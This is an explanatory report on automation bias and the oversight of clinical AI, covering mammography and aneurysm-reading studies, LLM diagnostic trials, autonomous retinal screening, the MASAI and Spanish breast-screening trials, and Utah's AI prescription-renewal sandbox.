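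On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI's wrong flags did not reduce accuracy in this way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly flagged mammograms with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three flags. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked unaided, but only two did with the AI. The flags had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

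Eye-tracking may explain why readers missed more cancers. Where the AI had missed a cancer, they paused on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, which Taib interprets as less effort searching. The difference is small, but Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. Psychologists have also found that people stop searching an image sooner when a cue directs them where to look, an effect that *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* examines.

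All ten readers used the AI in the second round, which weakens the design. They could simply have become more reluctant to call women back for further tests, which would explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The readers were also new to working with AI.

Wrong AI flags mislead less experienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Where the AI had wrongly flagged a healthy artery, inexperienced readers were certain that it was normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They asked for 21 follow-up MRI scans with the AI and nine without it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real practice in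 which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag they doubted, in case they were sued. Better judgment would not prevent these follow-ups, because the radiologists already suspect the AI is wrong. Many readers also assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, so they worried less about aneurysms it had not flagged. The same assumption could explain the missed cancers in Taib's experiment.

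A wrong flag gives the doctor a specific spot to check. To catch a missing flag, she has to search the whole image as if she had no AI, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save. Kim's readers were about a quarter faster with the AI, which may be partly because they searched less.

Taib's team want manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false flags, but they don't want more flags, which slow readers down. These aims conflict. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of seven studies, reports that moving from a strict flagging threshold to a much looser one in a system called Transpara cut missed cancers from about 0.12% of cases to 0.02%, but raised false alarms from 11% to 72%. A reader who sees flags on most healthy women will soon stop taking the flags seriously.

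### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians first took a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to work through six clinical vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

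Doctors who received advice without planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These figures are averages over six vignettes, and the second group received flawed advice on only three of them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the vignettes with flawed advice was about twice as large.

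The trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm from flawed advice, because every doctor in the trial had been trained. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points on the same vignettes, the training halved the harm, but if they would have lost 14, it made no difference. Testing this would have required untrained doctors too, some given error-free advice and some given flawed advice. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

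### Bad advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors may be too ready to accept advice from anyone. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts prepared all the advice, and each doctor received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Some doctors believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

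Both kinds of doctor were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore be just as likely as their colleagues to follow its wrong advice. The researchers also looked for traits that would identify the most susceptible doctors and found none. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the wrongly advised cases right, and about 28% got both wrong. Each radiologist had only two such cases, so some of this variation must be due to chance.

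A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice. This time the doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI, so the label can matter. Gaube and colleagues also note that in practice doctors usually look at a case before they ask a colleague about it, whereas software may present its answer first. Doctors also usually cannot discuss uncertainty in the answer with the software.

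Doctors can agree with a wrong AI without relying on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. The researchers studied the AI's own errors rather than planting any. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The same symptoms presumably misled both the AI and the doctors who could not see its suggestion.

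Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to the AI, and it was not statistically significant. The AI also raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The result is still a useful corrective to the planted-error studies, in which researchers may put a mistake into a case that the doctor would otherwise have found easy.

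### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of them, compared with 31.7% of the cases where they rejected it. Professors rejected it about twice as often as senior residents did, but were right in 11 of their 26 rejections.

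In another study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining patients' gullets for early cancer disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that experts generally trust AI less than novices do. This makes experts harder to mislead, but they also gain less from good advice, so doctors need a way to tell which advice to doubt.

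### Remedies for over-reliance

In Lahore, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether behavioural nudges, small changes in how information appears that leave people free to choose, could make doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the vignettes. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on ratings from three LLMs from different families.

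The doctors with the nudges scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small. The score covers all six vignettes, so some of the gain may have come from accepting good advice more readily rather than catching bad advice. The trial also does not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light.

The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three other AIs. They probably detect errors that somebody has inserted more easily than errors that LLMs tend to make, so the light might work less well on natural mistakes. If it does work, a clinic could use it to withhold doubtful advice or escalate the case, without relying on a busy doctor to notice a red light.

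A simpler warning also seems to help, at least among students. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Some were told that the AI was "20% wrong", others that it was "80% correct", and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The error warning made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias, but nobody knows whether the effect would last in a real clinic after months of good advice from the AI.

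Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations of the AI's advice affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In two studies explanations made clinicians trust wrong advice less, but in three they made wrong advice more damaging. According to Sánchez, one reason is that software often computes an explanation after the prediction, as an approximation that does not reproduce how the system reached its answer. A doctor may then find the explanation persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

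Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested displaying the AI's confidence. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI's confidence was low but did not help non-experts. Such displays can draw a doctor's attention to doubtful cases, but they cannot protect her from wrong advice that is shown with high confidence.

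The doctor could also form her own view before seeing the AI's. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier experiments in which people over-relied on computer marks more when the marks appeared at the start than when they appeared after an initial decision. But doctors who decide first may stick to their own mistakes. Jackson and colleagues' review included one study of the order of advice. Like Everett's trial, it found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The best order probably depends on whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate.

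Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors might rely on AI less if they had to ask for its advice. But in the Lahore trial, where advice was optional, the AI's errors still did harm.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In studies that deliberately give doctors wrong AI advice, the AI is wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. Real screening systems miss a cancer much less often, perhaps once in 1,000 examinations or fewer. But doctors are likely to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a low miss rate does not necessarily mean the danger is negligible.

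One reason is that deferring to an accurate system is usually the right choice. If a doctor who is wrong in 10% of cases and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The table shows how often that happens in 10,000 cases, assuming their errors are independent.

| AI's error rate | Disagreements where the AI is wrong | Disagreements where the doctor is wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree |
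|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 79% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

When they disagree, the doctor should usually trust herself if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, as in Dratsch's experiment. If the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, she would be right to keep her own answer in only nine of 1,008 disagreements. Always deferring to it would then lead her to make far fewer mistakes than she would alone, but she would catch none of the AI's mistakes. To do better, she needs evidence that distinguishes those nine cases, such as information from the patient that the AI doesn't have.

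A radiologist also gets very little practice at catching an AI's mistakes. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year with an AI that misses one cancer in 1,000 examinations, she will see about five such misses, and she may not hear about them until the women return with symptoms. Bainbridge's warning about watching a process in which very little happens applies here as well. Even prompt feedback may not help much, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from results that contradict an AI's suggestions. Lawyers are similarly tempted to stop looking up an AI's citations after the first fifty turn out to be real.

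The planted-error studies could therefore underestimate how often doctors miss each mistake in practice. They could also overestimate it, because a doctor whose patient might die has more reason to look carefully than a volunteer reading a test set. None of the experiments described here compared the same advice at high and very low error rates, so the question remains open.

Rare errors still do limited harm in total. If an AI missed 12 cancers in 10,000 examinations and Taib's figures held outside the laboratory, readers would find eight or nine of those cancers unaided and four or five with the AI, a loss of about four. The AI may easily make up for this loss by helping readers find other cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested readers on 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without, and found that they were more accurate overall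 with AI.

Asking a doctor to approve every output is thus a poor way to find the remaining errors of a very accurate system. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who worries that readers used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Doctors could also read a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's answers, which would keep automation bias out of the check. But the sample has to be large. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 500 has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and the hospital would need about 3,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%.

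## AI in eye and breast screening

Most people who attend screening are healthy, so a programme can save a lot of doctors' time if it can identify the results they don't need to see. A fully automated American test for diabetic eye disease gives its result without any doctor looking at the photographs. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, but a radiologist always made the decision.

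### A retinal test that needs no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which tests for the disease in primary care clinics. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how IDx-DR works.

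An operator at the clinic takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, software checks whether the images are clear and show the right area. If not, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. When the images are good enough, separate detectors check for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. If the system detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, guidelines recommend another check in a year.

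The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. The staff who operated the system had four hours' training and no previous experience of photographing eyes. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, which readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded without knowing the AI's results. Of the 819 patients with a usable result from both, 198 had more than mild disease. The AI detected 173 of these and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

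An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the clinic staff's less expert photographs and partly to the Wisconsin images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. Most of the missed cases were less serious, and the AI detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard, though those studies involved different patients.

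A specialist sees everyone the AI flags, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but probably not to unnecessary treatment. Nobody checks the patients it clears. In the trial it cleared 581 people, of whom 25, or about 4%, had the disease.

### What the retinal test leaves to others

The FDA's authorisation covers adults of 22 and over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so it does not show that the test is safe for patients who already have symptoms. The system does not look for other eye diseases. It did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. A specialist might have noticed these signs, and a patient who passes the test may assume that someone checked for other diseases.

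*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means that no physician reviews the images at the clinic, and that the system identifies patients for referral instead of making a final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. The FDA cleared a later competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three prospective studies of another competitor, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients.

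In the trial, the system gave no result for 33 patients (about 4%) because it could not grade their images. Ten of them had more than mild disease, a slightly higher rate than among the other patients, so a clinic would be wrong to assume that patients without a result are probably fine. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, made good photographs harder to take.

Whether AI screening protects patients' sight depends not only on its accuracy but also on how many patients take the test and act on a referral. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients with diabetes have retinopathy, and that half of all patients see a specialist who never misses it. The specialist finds 100 cases. If the clinic replaces these visits with the AI test and 80% of patients take it, the AI detects about 140 cases. But if only 60% of those patients then go to the specialist, 84 cases reach the specialist, fewer than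 before. AI screening does better only if at least 72% of them go. The pivotal trial did not measure how many patients would accept the test in ordinary care or how many would act on a referral.

Clinics can still have a person check an autonomous test's results afterwards, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024), two retina specialists in Switzerland reviewed all 2,282 images from 1,141 patients whom IDx-DR had screened. This is affordable in a study, but a clinic that did it for every patient would have to pay for the specialist time that the test was meant to save.

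### Sorting mammograms by risk

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify mammograms that don't need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 105,934 women in south-west Sweden joined the trial in 2021 and 2022. A computer randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

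In MASAI, the commercial system Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to read the image before turning on the marks. They decided whether to recall the woman for further tests and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. MASAI is therefore semi-automation, although one step is fully automated, since nobody approves the decision to skip the second reading for a particular woman.

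Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the AI risk score as they read the mammograms. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this is dangerous because wrong prompts mislead readers, but the MASAI researchers wanted to use this bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

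| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial also showed that dropping most second readings did not greatly increase interval cancers, which was its main purpose, but it did not show that AI reduced them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

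The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, a ratio that rises when screening finds more cancers even if interval cancers do not fall. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or not at all. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

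The evidence on whether AI screening increases overdiagnosis is mixed. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are a common source of overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

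The trial used only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. It had no group in which a single radiologist read mammograms without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the risk scores and how much from the marks.

### Readings for 10,000 mammograms

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the risk scores of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table scales them to 10,000 mammograms and compares three arrangements: ordinary double reading, MASAI's rule, and the same rule with no human reader for scores of 1 to 7. It leaves out the meetings about difficult cases, which added about 750 readings to each arrangement used in the trial.

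| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found in MASAI | Readings: double reading | Readings: MASAI | Readings: no reader for 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7,617 | 1.5 | 15,234 | 7,617 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 1,588 | 7.5 | 3,176 | 1,588 | 1,588 |
| 10 | 719 | 52 | 1,438 | 1,438 | 1,438 |
| No score | 76 | 0 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Total | 10,000 | 61 | 20,000 | 10,795 | 3,178 |

Removing the last reader from the lowest-risk group would save another 7,617 readings and miss one or two cancers. Radiologists read about 5,000 of these mammograms for each cancer they found. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of work per cancer. The estimate is based on only six cancers, so the true number missed could plausibly be between 0.5 and 3 per 10,000 women.

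Radiologists can also take a woman's symptoms into account, which the AI can't. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom radiologists recalled, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that cleared low-risk mammograms automatically would have to ask women about symptoms separately and escalate any who reported one, whatever their score.

Human readers would also fail to find most of the cancers that receive low AI scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examines 1,254 cancers in a programme with double reading, using an AI that scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Of the 135 cancers with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists had found 26 at screening, and the other 109 were interval cancers, which appeared between screening rounds. Many of these interval cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Improving the AI may not help much with them either. *Performance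 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

Human readers contribute far more at the high-risk end of the scale. The AI flagged 490 women in Lång's study as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. If the system had recalled all 490 automatically, another 301 women would have had further tests, in addition to the 861 whom radiologists recalled from the whole group. A few of the 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but most were probably spared needless alarm.

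### Trials that remove the last reader

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women has tested automatic clearing in practice. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital led the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026 and Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which mammograms that Transpara classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

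About two-thirds of examinations needed no radiologist, and reading work fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 10,000 women screened, there were ten more cancers found and about 60 more false alarms.

Automatic clearing can't have increased the number of cancers detected, since it can only cause some to be missed. The extra detections must have come from the AI's help with the mammograms that radiologists still read. The overall gain therefore doesn't show how many cancers, if any, automatic clearing missed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare this strategy with one in which radiologists read every mammogram with AI support.

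Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal breast examinations without direct review by a radiologist. The certification is valid in 32 countries. How much work such systems would save depends on their threshold for classing an examination as normal. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, the share of mammograms cleared automatically ranged from 20% to 70%.

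The line between scans that AI clears and scans that people read can also shift unintentionally. When Google installed its mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the images differed enough from the earlier test data that the thresholds needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In a programme with automatic clearing, a similar difference could leave more cancers among the scans that nobody reads.

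Missed cancers are too rare for a random sample to reveal them quickly. A screening programme would do better to track the share of mammograms the AI clears each week, which should hardly change, and to check later which of the cleared women developed cancer. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports the Spanish researchers' view that automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI must be in place before such a system is used.

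### Separate cases for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, propose dividing work this way more generally, with AI and radiologists each doing separate parts. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their editorial in *Radiology*. They think AI assistance has disappointed because radiologists don't know when to trust it, and so ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

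Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for example by summarizing the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the department can divide the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer dividing the cases. MASAI and the Spanish trial both used versions of this approach, but neither separated the roles completely, because the radiologists saw the AI's output on the cases they read.

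Dividing cases between an AI and radiologists can give more accurate results than either achieves alone, even when the AI is the weaker reader. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past mammograms in which the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, while the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%. When the AI cleared the mammograms it judged normal and assisted radiologists with the rest, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%, as the arithmetic of review predicts when only selected cases are escalated.

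Hospital data also suggest that having radiologists read the scans an AI calls negative often changes little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called negative and 84% of those it called positive. But a missed clot can kill within days, so reading every scan may be justified even if the AI was wrong on only a few of the 3% of negatives where radiologists disagreed. Automatic clearing suits breast screening better because disease is rare and most women will come back for another mammogram.

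Separating roles has several drawbacks. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI did not clear knows that it flagged them as suspicious, so it still influences her. This may be one reason recalls rose in Spain. Hiding the AI's opinion can also do harm. Under *selective prediction*, an AI gives its opinion on some cases and withholds it on others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but made clinicians miss more disease. Radiologists would also see fewer normal images, so Bainbridge's argument about operators who handle only the difficult moments applies to them.

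Other critics think the proposal abandons teamwork between clinicians and AI too soon. *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI "teammates" and cites a study in which highly skilled clinicians deferred to an AI's wrong answer even when their own first judgment had been right. That finding supports Rajpurkar and Topol at least as well, since clinicians cannot defer to an answer they never see.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". In AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Rishi Seth of the software company Rad AI replies that this view treats the job as image analysis alone and leaves out judgment. For screening mammograms, however, image analysis is most of the job, and AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports a Swedish study in which AI alone performed about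 as well as two radiologists. A better reason for keeping radiologists is that they dismissed many of the AI's strongest warnings in MASAI.

In 2020 the two main American radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in their field. They first wanted more rigorous testing and surveillance (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*) and evidence from wide use under supervision (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). MASAI and the Spanish trial provide much of what they asked for on mammograms, but don't cover other kinds of image.

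Staff may also be reluctant to rely on a result that nobody has signed. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), clinicians discussed an AI that would check chest X-rays to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. They thought that full automation would save intensive-care doctors time, but only if the AI also took "full responsibility" for the assessment. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) predicts that by 2035 AI will read far more routine images alone, while radiologists will remain accountable for the results. In one of its scenarios, a radiologist's name appears under reports that the AI has processed, which makes her review nominal if she has not looked at the images.

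## Prescriptions renewed by AI in Utah

Doctronic, an AI service, renews some prescriptions for people in Utah at $4 each. Under its agreement with the state, doctors approve every renewal at first, later check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and finally review a sample. Utah is trying to move a clinical decision from semi-automation to full automation in stages. The programme went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it in January.

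### The rules Utah set aside

The law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a government relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time and monitors the results. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the state's sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, for 12 months.

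The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal, and it relaxed some telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Every prescription carries a doctor's name, so in the later phases doctors can be named on renewals they have never seen. Patients keep their right to sue.

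A sandbox lets a regulator learn from a small supervised trial before changing the law for everyone, but the regulator also has an interest in the trial going well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the programme as designed "to clear regulatory hurdles and provide support" for companies using AI. The same office decides whether Doctronic is safe enough to proceed.

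### How the AI handles a request

The patient first proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. Doctronic then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

Next, the AI interviews her. It confirms how she takes the drug and what it is for, and asks whether it still works and about any side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests, allergies and symptoms, so the patient with the sore knee could mention her ibuprofen. But the AI depends on her answers. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that it cannot take a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, whereas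 a pharmacist can.

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict, suggest a complication or fall outside the guidelines, it refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

The original list of drugs the AI could renew had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

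### Three phases of review

The agreement sets out the following phases, with a later change to the first.

| Phase | What doctors review | When | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, for the first 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Before the pharmacy receives it | In the loop |
| Two | Every renewal, for the next 1,000 | Afterwards | On the loop |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | On the loop |

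Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes looser review requirements than the agreement, with doctors checking a 10% sample in phase two and a random sample in phase three. The state's letters support the agreement's stricter terms.

Phase one originally covered 250 patients in total. If most of them had requested cholesterol tablets, the AI would have begun to renew blood thinners on its own after doctors had checked very few of those renewals. Counting each drug group separately prevents this, and the company also needs the office's approval to move past phase one.

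Even so, 250 cases are too few to reliably reveal a rare error. If the AI made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 would contain none. Phase two is a better test, but by then the patient may already have the tablets. In phase three, an AI with the same error rate that renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month would make about one dangerous mistake a month. Doctors reviewing a 5–10% sample would see one about every 10 to 20 months.

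In July, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that doctors were still reviewing every order. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop", although the AI was "doing all the work". Many early reports gave the impression that doctors were no longer involved. The state's press release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the system "autonomous" and Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. Even on the day Perrone's report appeared, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor".

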